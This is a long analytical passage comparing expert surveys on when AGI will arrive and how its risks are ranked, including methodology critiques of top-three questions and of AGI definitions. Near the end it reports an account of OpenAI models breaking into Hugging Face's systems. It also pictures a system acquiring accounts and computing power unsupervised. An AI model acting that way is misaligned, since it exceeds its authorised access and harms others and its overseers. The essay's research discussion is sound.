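The survey most often cited as evidence that AI researchers do not fear for humanity's survival comes from University College London. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from people who had published AI papers. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, well before publication. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The response rate was 7.6 percent, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who answered may differ from those who did not.

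The researchers also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people responded. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into about fifty categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use was the largest category, at 10.6 percent, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use at 9.9 percent, misinformation at 8.8 percent and the effect on jobs at 7.1 percent. Existential risk came to 3.4 percent.

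In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), a member of the team adds that a larger group, 4.0 percent, was worried about whether people could control advanced AI or align it with human values. The difference is only about 22 people out of 3,718.

The share of answers that express this concern depends partly on how the categories are drawn. Three smaller categories also contain worries about very capable AI: the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and the loss of human agency or meaning (1.0 percent). All five categories add up to 12 percent, more than any single category on the list, but this is an upper limit because some answers fell into more than one category. Grouping the worries about how people use AI raises their share too, with nearly 25 percent of answers mentioning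 malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However one counts, at least twice as many researchers named the ways people use AI as named the danger of it becoming too capable or escaping control.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology and worry about how it is used, not about a future superintelligence. The answers are consistent with that conclusion, but each respondent could give only one worry, so anyone who considered extinction a close second could not show it.

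The survey also did not ask when AGI would arrive, only whether respondents agreed that it was inevitable. Fifty-one percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed, and 25 percent did neither. The question did not define AGI, and a researcher who expects AGI in 2100 could agree that it is inevitable.

Other evidence suggests that many researchers did not expect AGI soon. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It is easy to understand why people with that view would rank misinformation above extinction as a risk.

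What respondents expected of AI had some effect on what they feared from it. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5 percent said they were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Those who rejected inevitability were much more likely to be worried about hype, at 10 percent against 2 percent. Even so, about 95 percent of the believers named something other than existential risk or alignment. They were also more likely to agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, so many of them were evidently enthusiastic about AGI.

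### Foreign policy experts and the government of AI

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, surveyed a group that more closely resembles the security practitioners. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from CFR members and people at partner institutes around the world. The survey opened on 30 April 2026, the same day as the IST survey, and closed on 16 June. Of those who gave their location, 84 percent were in North America, and of those who gave their age, 41 percent were 65 or older.

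CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked about the state of the world in 2035 but not about AGI. It told respondents to think about the most advanced AI of the time, whatever that turned out to be. The results therefore can't distinguish someone who imagined superhuman machines from someone who imagined a better chatbot. The survey also didn't ask respondents to rank the risks of AI overall.

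Brandt and Segal describe job displacement, democratic backsliding and the capture of regulators by AI companies as top concerns. These were three of the four named answers to a question about where slow-moving institutions were most likely to cause social or political instability. The fourth was courts that could not deal with harms from AI, and there was also an "other" box. Loss of control was not a named answer, so its absence from the results is no evidence of how important the respondents thought it was.

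Human control did appear in a question about military escalation, where respondents ranked four sources of risk, including autonomous weapons acting without adequate human control. Brandt and Segal also list the loss of control of autonomous systems among the reasons respondents gave for thinking conflict more likely. As in the IST survey, the danger came up when the question described it in military terms.

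The experts agreed most clearly about governance. More than 80 percent expected international rules on AI to be fragmented, and only 5 percent thought domestic institutions would keep up with the technology. Respondents also rated seven possible events separately, and more than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent if it happened. In a shorter article on the results, CFR overstated this finding by writing that more than 70 percent considered such an accident the most likely trigger for change. Respondents did not say how likely an accident was or compare it with the other events.

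These results are not evidence for or against the gap. They suggest that some experts on international affairs think about AI mainly as a problem of institutions and power. Such experts could consider AGI very dangerous and still name unprepared governments when asked about threats.

### How general the gap is

The direct evidence that experts expect AGI soon but rank other threats higher comes from two groups, the IST respondents and the Atlantic Council's strategists. Both consist largely of people who work on security and international affairs, and both include many Americans. They are used to thinking about wars and hostile states, and they rank those dangers first. This evidence is too narrow to show that professionals in general do the same. Risk managers, for example, might answer quite differently.

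The safety leaders show that people can expect AGI soon and be intensely concerned about it, though their line of work selects for such concern. Their median date and the security practitioners' are only a year apart, at 2032 and 2033, so timing doesn't explain why the two groups' estimates of danger differ so much.

Worrying most about human misuse is much more common than the gap. Adversarial misuse and disinformation topped the IST ranking, where the median date for AGI was 2032. Researchers in 2023, whose median was 2047, gave their highest ratings to false information and the manipulation of opinion, followed closely by dangerous groups with powerful tools. Researchers in 2024, who gave no dates, put malicious use first. The questions differed too much for an exact comparison, but the order of concerns looks similar whether respondents thought AGI was six years away or twenty-four.

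If that is right, expecting AGI soon is not why security practitioners rank its risks low, and they might rank them much the same if they expected it in 2050. It is harder to explain why the date makes so little difference. Among researchers who believed AGI is inevitable, 5 percent were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Safety leaders who expected AGI earlier estimated the danger as only slightly higher. The clearest effect of dates on priorities was the safety leaders' split over funding for work on misaligned AI, and they already considered losing control a serious possibility.

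## How much of the gap comes from the way the questions are asked?

The form of the questions probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. A top-three question leaves out any threat that a respondent would have put fourth, so it can understate concern about AGI. Direct questions about extinction or loss of control may have the opposite effect, because they bring up dangers that respondents might not have raised themselves. In a 2026 study, AI experts rated risks and also chose their top three. Some risks ranked very differently on the two measures, but AI pursuing its own goals was outside the top five on both.

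### What a top-three question measures

Suppose ten officials rate the threats from AI on a scale from 0 to 10 and then name their top three. All ten give AGI an 8, but each rates three other threats higher. Three of the officials give sabotage of the power grid a 10 and put it in their top three, while the other seven give it a 1.

| Threat | Mean rating | Share who put it in their top three | Score under IST's method |
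|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 8.0 | 0 percent | 0 |
| Grid sabotage | 3.7 | 30 percent | 0.3 to 0.9 |

The mean for grid sabotage is (3 × 10 + 7 × 1) / 10 = 3.7. Its score under IST's 3-2-1-0 method depends on where the three officials placed it. AGI is rated much higher than grid sabotage but scores zero on the other two measures.

A top-three question favours threats that a minority feels strongly about over threats that everyone considers fairly serious. Whether this lowers AGI's ranking depends on how opinion is spread. IST respondents disagreed sharply about the chance of losing control of AI, and a quarter of them put it at 75 percent or higher. That looks more like the split over grid sabotage in the example than the agreement about AGI. If everyone in that quarter had chosen a loss-of-control option, it would have reached about 25 percent from their answers alone.

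Whether a survey reports shares or scores matters too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report shares for the threats to national security but average scores for the risks of bringing AI into the military. A threat that 39 percent of respondents choose would score 0.39 if they all put it third and 1.17 if they all put it first. Security flaws in AI systems and ceding agency tied at 39 percent, so one could score up to three times as high as the other.

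Ratings have a weakness too, because they tend to bunch together. IST respondents also rated a set of diplomatic and geopolitical risks from 1 ("not concerned") to 5 ("extremely concerned"), and the averages all fell between 2.83 and 3.79. Someone deciding where to spend a limited budget would learn little from averages this close. Rankings are more useful for that, as long as nobody reads a low rank as a lack of concern.

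### A study that used both formats

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked the same panel for ratings and for a top three. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland led the work, a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. MIT's summary for general readers, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists risk managers from financial firms, staff of government AI safety institutes, academics and policymakers among the panelists.

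The study covered 24 risks. To rate a risk's severity, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no further precautions, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

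Respondents rated only the risks they knew about professionally. But they all saw the full list for the last question, which asked for the three risks that most concerned them over the same five years.

| Risk | Mean severity, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5 percent | 21.6 percent |
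| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6 percent | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 percent | 26.8 percent |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0 percent | 23.5 percent |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8 percent | Outside the top five |
| AI misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17 percent | Outside the top five |

Power centralisation ranked high on both measures, as did weapons and cyberattacks. Competitive dynamics, a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest severity but was not among the five most common concerns. Deliberate disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1 percent) and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 percent) took the places of competitive dynamics and false information on the list of concerns.

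The largest difference that Saeri and colleagues describe is for overreliance, or people trusting AI too much or becoming dependent on it. It ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. They suggest that some risks may be more noticeable to people outside the relevant field, or that experts cared about things the severity scale did not capture. The wording of the questions could also explain the gap. Overreliance is already common and seldom kills anyone, so an expert could be fairly sure that it will cause harm by 2030 and still rate its severity low.

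This is good evidence that rating and choosing can produce different orders, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from the question format. Only 111 panel members claimed expertise in overreliance, whereas everyone could choose it as a concern. If those 111 were less alarmed than their colleagues, overreliance would have moved up the list even if the question had stayed the same.

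The order by severity is also less firm than it looks from the ranks alone. The first and fifth risks are only 0.05 points apart on a five-point scale, while the severity of every risk fell by at least 0.36 points when practical precautions were assumed.

### Where AI pursuing its own goals came

AI misalignment, the study's term for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human goals or values, is the closest item on the list to the classic fear about AGI. It was not among the five most common concerns, so at most 21.6 percent of the experts chose it. It also missed the top five by severity, where experts did not have to choose between risks. The limit of three choices therefore cannot be the only reason it did not lead the list of concerns.

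But its chance of causing a catastrophe was high. The experts put it at 9 percent with practical precautions. Saeri and colleagues report this as a fall of 8 points, so the figure without precautions was about 17 percent. That is higher than the 12.8 percent for false information, even though false information had the higher mean severity. An invented example shows how this can happen.

| Level of harm | Value | Risk A | Risk B |
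|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 15 percent | 3 percent |
| Minor | 2 | 20 percent | 12 percent |
| Substantial | 3 | 25 percent | 35 percent |
| Severe | 4 | 23 percent | 37 percent |
| Catastrophic | 5 | 17 percent | 13 percent |
| **Mean severity** | | **3.07** | **3.45** |

Risk A is more likely to be catastrophic, but it is also much more likely to do little harm, which lowers its average severity. Misalignment may well follow the same pattern. Its chance of catastrophe was one of those the experts disagreed about most, because there are no past cases to base an estimate on. Someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes would rank misalignment higher than its average severity suggests.

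The five-year window matters even more for AGI, because it ended in September 2030, about two years before the median date IST respondents gave for AGI. An expert who expected AGI in 2032 could have considered misalignment the worst danger of the century and still have given it a moderate rating for the period up to 2030. The Delphi study is therefore much better evidence about survey formats than about AGI.

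How the researchers divided the list also affected the results. Their definition of dangerous capabilities included deception and self-proliferation (an AI system spreading copies of itself), and it covered harm from misaligned systems as well as from malicious people. An expert who feared that an advanced system would escape human control could reasonably have chosen either dangerous capabilities or misalignment. If the study had combined the two, at least 21.6 percent would have chosen the combined item, and as many as 43.2 percent if misalignment fell just short of the top five and nobody chose both. The combined item could easily have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks, the most common concern at 26.8 percent.

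IST's list grouped biological and cyber weapons under adversarial misuse, which 72 percent of respondents chose. If the two had been separate options, fewer respondents would probably have chosen each one, although a respondent could have chosen both.

One item in the Delphi study shows how the wording of a question can distort the answers. It asked experts to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale had no category for harm to an AI system. Experts had to adapt the category for human and civil rights, and several wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low rating as a judgement that these risks were unimportant. A survey can similarly miss a worry about AGI that fits none of the listed options.

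### Open questions and questions about extinction

A list reminds people of dangers they might not mention in answer to an open question. When University College London asked AI researchers for the one thing that most worried them, 3.4 percent of answers were about existential risk and 1.0 percent about the loss of human agency or meaning. In the IST survey, 39 percent of respondents picked ceding agency from a list. They could make three choices instead of one and worked in a different profession, but seeing the idea in print probably raised the figure.

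The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked researchers directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of them gave at least 5 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several researchers' objections to this approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part.

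Dietterich argued that many of the questions came from the point of view of people who already feared an existential catastrophe. Some asked respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully, and the survey did not ask them to justify their numbers.

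Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She thought that at least one survey should ask about it, though not to the exclusion of everything else. This is a good answer to the complaint about the choice of subject. In an open question, 3.4 percent of respondents named existential risk, but the only way to find out what the other 96.6 percent think about it is to ask them.

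Her reply does not address the assumption that the machine will exist. Questions that make this assumption are legitimate, but the answers are conditional risks, and readers have to remember the condition. If a researcher sees a 50 percent chance that someone will build such a machine, and a 10 percent chance of extinction if someone does, the forecast risk from the machine is 5 percent, and a headline that gave it as 10 percent would double it.

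Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it did not specify how or when AI would cause extinction, or what the AI would be capable of. When respondents each imagine a different event, their median answer does not describe any of those events very well.

If many sceptics refused to take part for the same reason as Dietterich, the results would overstate the field's concern. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 answered, or roughly one in seven. Scientific American does not estimate how many stayed away for that reason, or how much the wording raised the answers of those who took part. Its headline presents the exaggeration as a fact, but the article shows only that some researchers suspect it.

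The definition of a catastrophe can also change the numbers a lot. The Delphi panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. Saeri and colleagues compare this with forecasting tournaments that used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million, and produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Different people took part in the tournaments, so the definition is not the only reason for the difference.

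Asking about risks one at a time may push the answers up as well. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85,

or 85 percent. Few of the experts would probably have given that figure if someone had asked for it. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation, because the outcomes are likely to be correlated and the study did not ask about them together. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat separate probabilities as a more accurate record of opinion than a ranking.

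If direct questions raise the probabilities people give, the median of 33 percent for loss of control in the IST results somewhat overstates everyday concern. The ranking understates that concern if top-three questions hide serious worries. Both effects may be present, and each would exaggerate the contrast between the forecasts and the ranking, but neither would explain why adversarial misuse came first by such a wide margin.

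### The order of the options

IST showed every respondent the options in the same order. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results if people were more likely to choose options near the top of a list. The usual remedy is to shuffle the options for each respondent. IST did not do this, so we cannot tell from its data whether the order made any difference.

If an option's position in the list shifted its result by 5 percentage points, five or six of the 111 people would have answered differently. That would be enough to break the tie between ceding agency and security flaws, but far too little to close the 21-point gap between adversarial misuse and disinformation or the 33-point gap between adversarial misuse and ceding agency. The order of the list could therefore have affected which option came third, but is unlikely to have determined which came first.

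Being interviewed may also have affected the answers of sixteen respondents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that people may give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer than to a screen, and an official might hesitate to name a danger that sounds like science fiction. But even if all sixteen had left out an AGI-related threat for this reason, that threat's share would have fallen by only about 14 percentage points.

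### Whether the same people hold both views

The gap is a claim about individuals, namely that the same person expects AGI soon and gives its risks low priority. Group totals can support a claim like this only up to a point. In the IST survey, 63 percent of respondents expected AGI by 2032 and 39 percent chose ceding agency. Even if everyone who chose it was among the 63 percent, that would leave

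63 − 39 = 24 percent

who expected AGI by then and did not choose it. The true share could be higher but not lower, as long as the same people answered both questions.

The same subtraction works for any AGI-related option further down the list. If 20 percent of respondents chose an option, at least 43 percent must have expected AGI by 2032 and left that option out. If 10 percent chose it, the minimum rises to 53 percent.

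However, these minimums apply to one option at a time, and someone who left out ceding agency may have chosen another AGI-related threat. If the list included sudden loss of control, up to 78 percent of respondents could have chosen either that or ceding agency. That is more than the 63 percent who expected AGI by 2032, so the minimum share who expected AGI by then and chose neither is zero. With 2035 as the cut-off, it is about 2 percent. The published shares therefore do not rule out that almost everyone who expected AGI soon put some form of losing control in their top three, though this would take an unlikely pattern of answers.

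Missing answers weaken the minimums further. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues calculate each percentage from the people who gave a valid answer to that question, and the number can vary from one question to the next. Suppose that all 111 respondents gave a date, so that about 70 expected AGI by 2032, but only 100 answered the question about threats. Thirty-nine of those would have chosen ceding agency. The eleven who skipped the question might all have expected AGI by 2032, which leaves at least

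70 − 39 − 11 = 20 people

who expected AGI by then and are known to have left ceding agency out. That is 18 percent of the sample instead of 24 percent.

There is a maximum as well as a minimum. Sixty-one percent of respondents left out ceding agency, so if everyone answered both questions, the share who did this and also expected AGI by 2032 was somewhere between 24 and 61 percent. If the date a person gave had no connection with the threats they chose, it would be about

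0.63 × 0.61 ≈ 0.38,

or 38 percent.

At the low end of this range, 24 percent, about 62 percent of those who expected AGI by 2032 would have chosen ceding agency, and nobody who expected it later would have. People who expected AGI early would then be the most worried about losing control. At the high end, 61 percent, only about 3 percent of those who expected AGI by 2032 would have chosen ceding agency, and everyone who expected it later would have. Both extremes are implausible, but each would produce exactly the totals IST published.

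## Do people mean the same thing by AGI when they date it and when they rank it?

Some respondents probably don't. IST's definition of AGI covers how much a system knows and how well it reasons, but not how independently it acts. A respondent can therefore date AGI to 2032, picture an expert machine that does what it is told, and see little threat in it. This ambiguity may explain why respondents who expect AGI soon don't rank it higher among threats. It explains much less of the contrast between respondents' forecasts of losing control of AI and their ranking of threats, because neither depends on the word "AGI".

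### One date for two machines

Suppose two officials both answer 2032 in the IST survey. One, a logistics planner, pictures a system that can draft a supply plan, check the terms of a treaty and diagnose a faulty radar as well as a good specialist, but only when asked. The other, a retired intelligence officer, pictures a system that sets its own intermediate goals, obtains the accounts and computing power it needs, and keeps working while its operators sleep. Both have followed the instructions, because "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains" could describe either system.

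The planner, who pictures AGI as an obedient expert, sees little danger in the machine itself and more in the people who might get hold of it. That view would lead to a ranking much like the one IST found. An enemy could use the machine to do harm (adversarial misuse) or to write propaganda (disinformation). A thief could steal it or tamper with it (security flaws), and its owners could come to rely on it for decisions they used to make themselves (ceding agency). These were the four most common answers, and none requires a machine with aims of its own. But respondents who weren't thinking about AGI at all could have produced the same ranking, so the match only suggests that they shared the planner's view.

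Some written answers fit the planner's picture. When IST asked about intelligence work, most respondents described AI as sifting huge amounts of data and freeing human analysts for harder thinking. On loss of control, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report an argument that people can still manage systems that lack volition.

One person can also hold both pictures of AGI and switch between them. She thinks of the expert system when she is given a definition and asked for a date, but when asked about threats, she thinks of the runaway machine from films, decides it is far-fetched, and names something else. The survey may have encouraged this, because its question about threats concerned AI in general and comes before the AGI questions in the published report. If the questionnaire followed the same order, respondents chose their top three threats before being asked about AGI.

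### How much the wording moves a date

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how far wording can shift a forecast. The researchers' answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50 percent chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later.

The two events are close in logic. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, then a machine that does every task better than people can also do every occupation. All occupations should therefore become automatable no later than the day machines win at every task, which means that

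P(all occupations automatable by 2047) ≥ P(machines better at every task by 2047) = 0.5.

The answers put the probability on the left below one half. The two dates are in the wrong order as well as far apart.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to deployment, reasoning that full automation requires employers to adopt the machines. Adoption could easily take decades. But "automatable" describes what machines could do, so this explanation works only if respondents took the word to include adoption. Respondents may also have pictured particular jobs, such as nursing or plumbing, when they read "occupation", and keyboard work when they read the more abstract "every task". Some may have thought that a job is more than its tasks, since somebody has to be responsible for the result.

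Sarma and colleagues note that the way a question is framed can move estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition is held fixed. The date for full automation also changed more between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, coming forward by 48 years, compared with 13 years for the date at which machines outperform humans at every task.

A shift of ten or fifteen years would put the IST respondents' median in the 2040s, which few people would call soon. But there is some reason to think a stricter definition would move their date by less than that. The AI safety leaders used a more demanding definition, which included manual work, and their median was only a year later. Although the groups differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, people who expect very fast progress probably expect one threshold to follow soon after another, so their dates depend less on which threshold is used.

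It can matter a great deal to how dangerous they think AGI is.

### What different definitions imply about danger

One approach, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, grades systems by level. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes this scale as separating depth (performance on specific tasks) from breadth (generality across tasks). Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that "expert" AGI performs at the 90th percentile of people and "superintelligent" AI outperforms everyone. The scale covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and self-evaluation.

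On this scale, "AGI by 2032" is an incomplete forecast because it does not specify a level. A system that matches a typical person at most desk work would be disruptive, but one that outperforms everyone at planning would be much more serious for a defence ministry. The level of current systems is also disputed. Todd reports that the framework, including its 2025 update, places them at "emerging" AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that Morris and colleagues considered them competent narrow AI and not AGI at any level.

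Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly in economic terms, as systems that can do most economically valuable work, in many different fields, at least as well as people can. They chose this wording to stress measurable performance over the independent pursuit of goals. A professional with this definition in mind will naturally think first of lost jobs, which are unlikely to appear on a list of threats to national security. Economically valuable work also includes finding flaws in software and designing viruses, so AGI could still be dangerous under this definition, but the definition draws attention away from those risks.

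A third approach borrows from the testing of human intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, such as general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each a weight of 10 percent. A system that passes everything scores 100 percent and counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both got nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information from experience. (Companies have released much stronger models since then.)

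The ten abilities include planning, as part of reasoning, but not autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. If it is, a machine could score 100 percent and still act only when prompted. A system could also be dangerous with a much lower score, because the tests leave out specialised know-how and include abilities, such as auditory processing, that hacking does not require. The score measures how close a system is to a human mind, which is a poor guide to how much harm it could do.

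Surveys also use their own definitions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. That is a much higher bar than matching a well-educated adult, and it makes the design of new weapons an obvious concern. The same date would therefore be a very different prediction under each definition.

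### The dispute over whether AGI already exists

These definitions produce different answers even about whether AGI already exists. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, Nature, February 2026) argued that it does. The paper compared AI with ordinary people, none of whom is perfect or good at everything, and concluded that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

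Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replied that AGI is here only "if we squint". He traced the argument that it is here to functionalism, a theory of mind under which we judge a machine by how it behaves. Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery gives a different reason to reject that argument, because it requires human-level ability across the full range it tests and GPT-5 fell far short in part of that range.

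The consultancy Forrester also thinks AGI is here, but by its own definition. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester says that "competent" AGI, the first of its four stages, arrived in 2026 with OpenAI's Astra model. It says a later stage, "independent" AGI, could come as early as next year. Forrester therefore gives separate dates for the planner's machine and the intelligence officer's.

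For people who think AGI has already arrived, its arrival was evidently not a catastrophe, so most of what they fear must come later. They could rank disinformation first without overlooking AGI. IST's definition excluded this view because it described AGI-like systems as future ones that would outperform current AI. A respondent who agreed with Chen and colleagues had to either give a date for a more capable system or give an answer that did not match what they believed.

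Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) took the opposite view in November, in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*. They call the expectation of AGI soon "baseless" and conclude that any rational estimate of the risk of an AI apocalypse should be minuscule. They argue that nobody can give a precise plan for building AGI, and that nothing suggests AI systems will work out how to do it on their own. People who hold this view don't show the gap between forecast and priority, because they don't expect AGI soon.

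"Nobody has a plan" is weak support for "the risk is minuscule." If nobody knows how to build AGI, forecasts of its arrival should be very uncertain, which leaves some probability that it arrives early.

Hattiangadi and colleagues also say that it is misleading to describe today's AI agents as having "gone rogue", because the agents lack intentions. They apply this to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems. In their account, OpenAI had trained the models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with inadequate supervision. They hold OpenAI fully responsible, which may be right, but the models broke into another company's systems whether or not they had any intentions.

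Their account also shows that the two machines in the example differ little. A company can make an obedient expert much more like an independent agent by connecting it to software tools and leaving it to run. The planner may well be correct that her machine does nothing without instructions, but she would be unwise to assume that nobody will give it a broad instruction and walk away. The distinction can therefore explain why some respondents were not alarmed by AGI, but it doesn't show that they were right.

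### When AGI is spread across the list

AGI would be a cause of harm, while most of the threats on IST's list are harms or ways of inflicting them. AGI could add to nearly all of those threats, and experts who write about its dangers often describe the same threats.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked US senators to imagine a model equivalent to a million of the best human programmers and warned that it could significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. An IST respondent with the same fear would probably have chosen adversarial misuse or security flaws. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) has AGI in its title but covers a meeting on AI and biology that paid particular attention to deliberate misuse, which IST's largest category would also include. *AI National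 Security Scenarios*, a workshop report on preparing for AGI or ASI within five years, lists cyberattack alongside the gradual displacement of human decisions and loss of control.

If a list already has entries for misuse, security flaws and ceding agency, a separate entry for AGI would cover only the remaining risks, mainly the danger of a machine that suddenly escapes control and acts on its own aims.

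Suppose that the respondent who put misuse first, disinformation second and security flaws third could measure her worry in points, and that IST's list had included an entry for AGI acting on its own. The numbers are invented.

| Threat | Worry about AI short of AGI | Worry about AGI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Disinformation | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 20 | 15 | 35 |
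| Ceding agency | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| AGI acting on its own | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| **All threats** | **95** | **95** | **190** |

AGI acting on its own comes last, with 15 points, even though AGI accounts for half of everything she worries about. If the list had combined all the effects of AGI in one entry and limited the others to lesser systems, the same opinions would have put AGI first with 95 points and disinformation second with 35.

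The same thing could have happened in IST's question about military risks. The option with the third-highest average score was that adversaries' AI would erode US technological superiority. Anyone who feared that China would build AGI first had good reason to choose it.

How much this overlap affects the real ranking depends on how many respondents had AGI in mind when they chose misuse. The optional parts of the survey suggest that many were thinking of nearer-term AI. At most 25 people answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons. Of these, 33 percent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk that someone would develop a bioweapon, and another 37 percent expected it to do so within two or three years. At most 42 people answered the cybersecurity questions, and 92 percent of them thought AI agents could already discover software vulnerabilities autonomously.

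Most of these people think the danger of misuse starts before 2032. AGI could make that danger much worse, so their answers don't rule out a large overlap between the two, but they had enough reason to rank misuse first even without expecting AGI.

### Practitioners who reject the term

Some respondents objected to the term itself. "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote in the open comments. Another argued that the government could improve its capabilities without taking a view on how likely AGI was. Others distrusted the companies that use the term, and one predicted that these companies would "continue to manipulate the definitions" to attract investment.

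There is a reasonable case for this position. An official deciding whether to let a model screen satellite images needs to know how often it makes mistakes, and knowing whether it counts as AGI will not help. Definitions of AGI also vary enough that a company can choose one its latest product meets. But a government that plans only for specific capabilities may never consider what happens when many of them arrive together in one system, and "AGI" is at least a name for that possibility.

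If these respondents gave a date anyway, they were applying a definition they did not believe in. Their date would then count towards the median of 2032, while their top three threats reflected what they really thought about. They would appear to expect AGI soon and give its risks low priority, without having any settled belief about AGI.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this group "a vocal minority" and do not give its size. If it had ten members, that would be 9 percent of the sample, and removing them would probably not change the overall pattern much. People who reject the term may also still worry about the risks. In the same set of comments, one respondent complained that people were greatly overestimating the returns from current AI and "vastly underestimating the risks".

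### When the question names loss of control

The survey's question about loss of control avoids most of these problems, because someone who considers AGI a marketing term can answer it as easily as someone who expects AGI in 2032. "Ceding agency", the closest named option in the threat ranking, does not depend on the definition of AGI either.

At least about half the sample gave loss of control a probability of 10 percent or more and left ceding agency out of their top three. Confusion about the meaning of AGI cannot explain that. Some of them may have read "outside human control" loosely, since people who had a brief security breach in mind could think it likely and rank it low without contradicting themselves.

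Definitions also don't explain why the safety leaders were so much more worried than the security practitioners. The definition of AGI given to the leaders was about economic roles, and neither it nor IST's required a machine with its own goals. The leaders may, however, have had a more alarming picture of AGI in mind.

People who agree on terms still disagree about timelines and risk. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both. Familiarity with the arguments may be part of the reason. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments could make people worry, or people who already worry could be more likely to learn them.

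A survey could measure the effect of ambiguity directly by asking a random half of its respondents to date and rank an AGI that acts only on instructions, and the other half to date and rank one that acts independently. If the two dates were close but the independent system ranked much higher, differences in what people picture when they read "AGI" would explain much of the gap between date and rank. If both systems ranked low, something else would have to explain the gap.

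## Does AGI fall outside the risks that professionals are paid to manage?

AGI falls only partly outside the risks that professionals are paid to manage. National security officials spend their careers on foreign adversaries, so when asked about threats to national security, they may think of enemies before accidents at American companies. AGI also fits badly into government risk registers, which require a defined event, a short time window and an owner. But most IST respondents deal with AI's risks as part of their job, and AI researchers, whose jobs are quite different, also worry most about human misuse. Job responsibilities probably explain some of the ranking, mainly why adversarial misuse comes first.

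### Problems that belong to a profession

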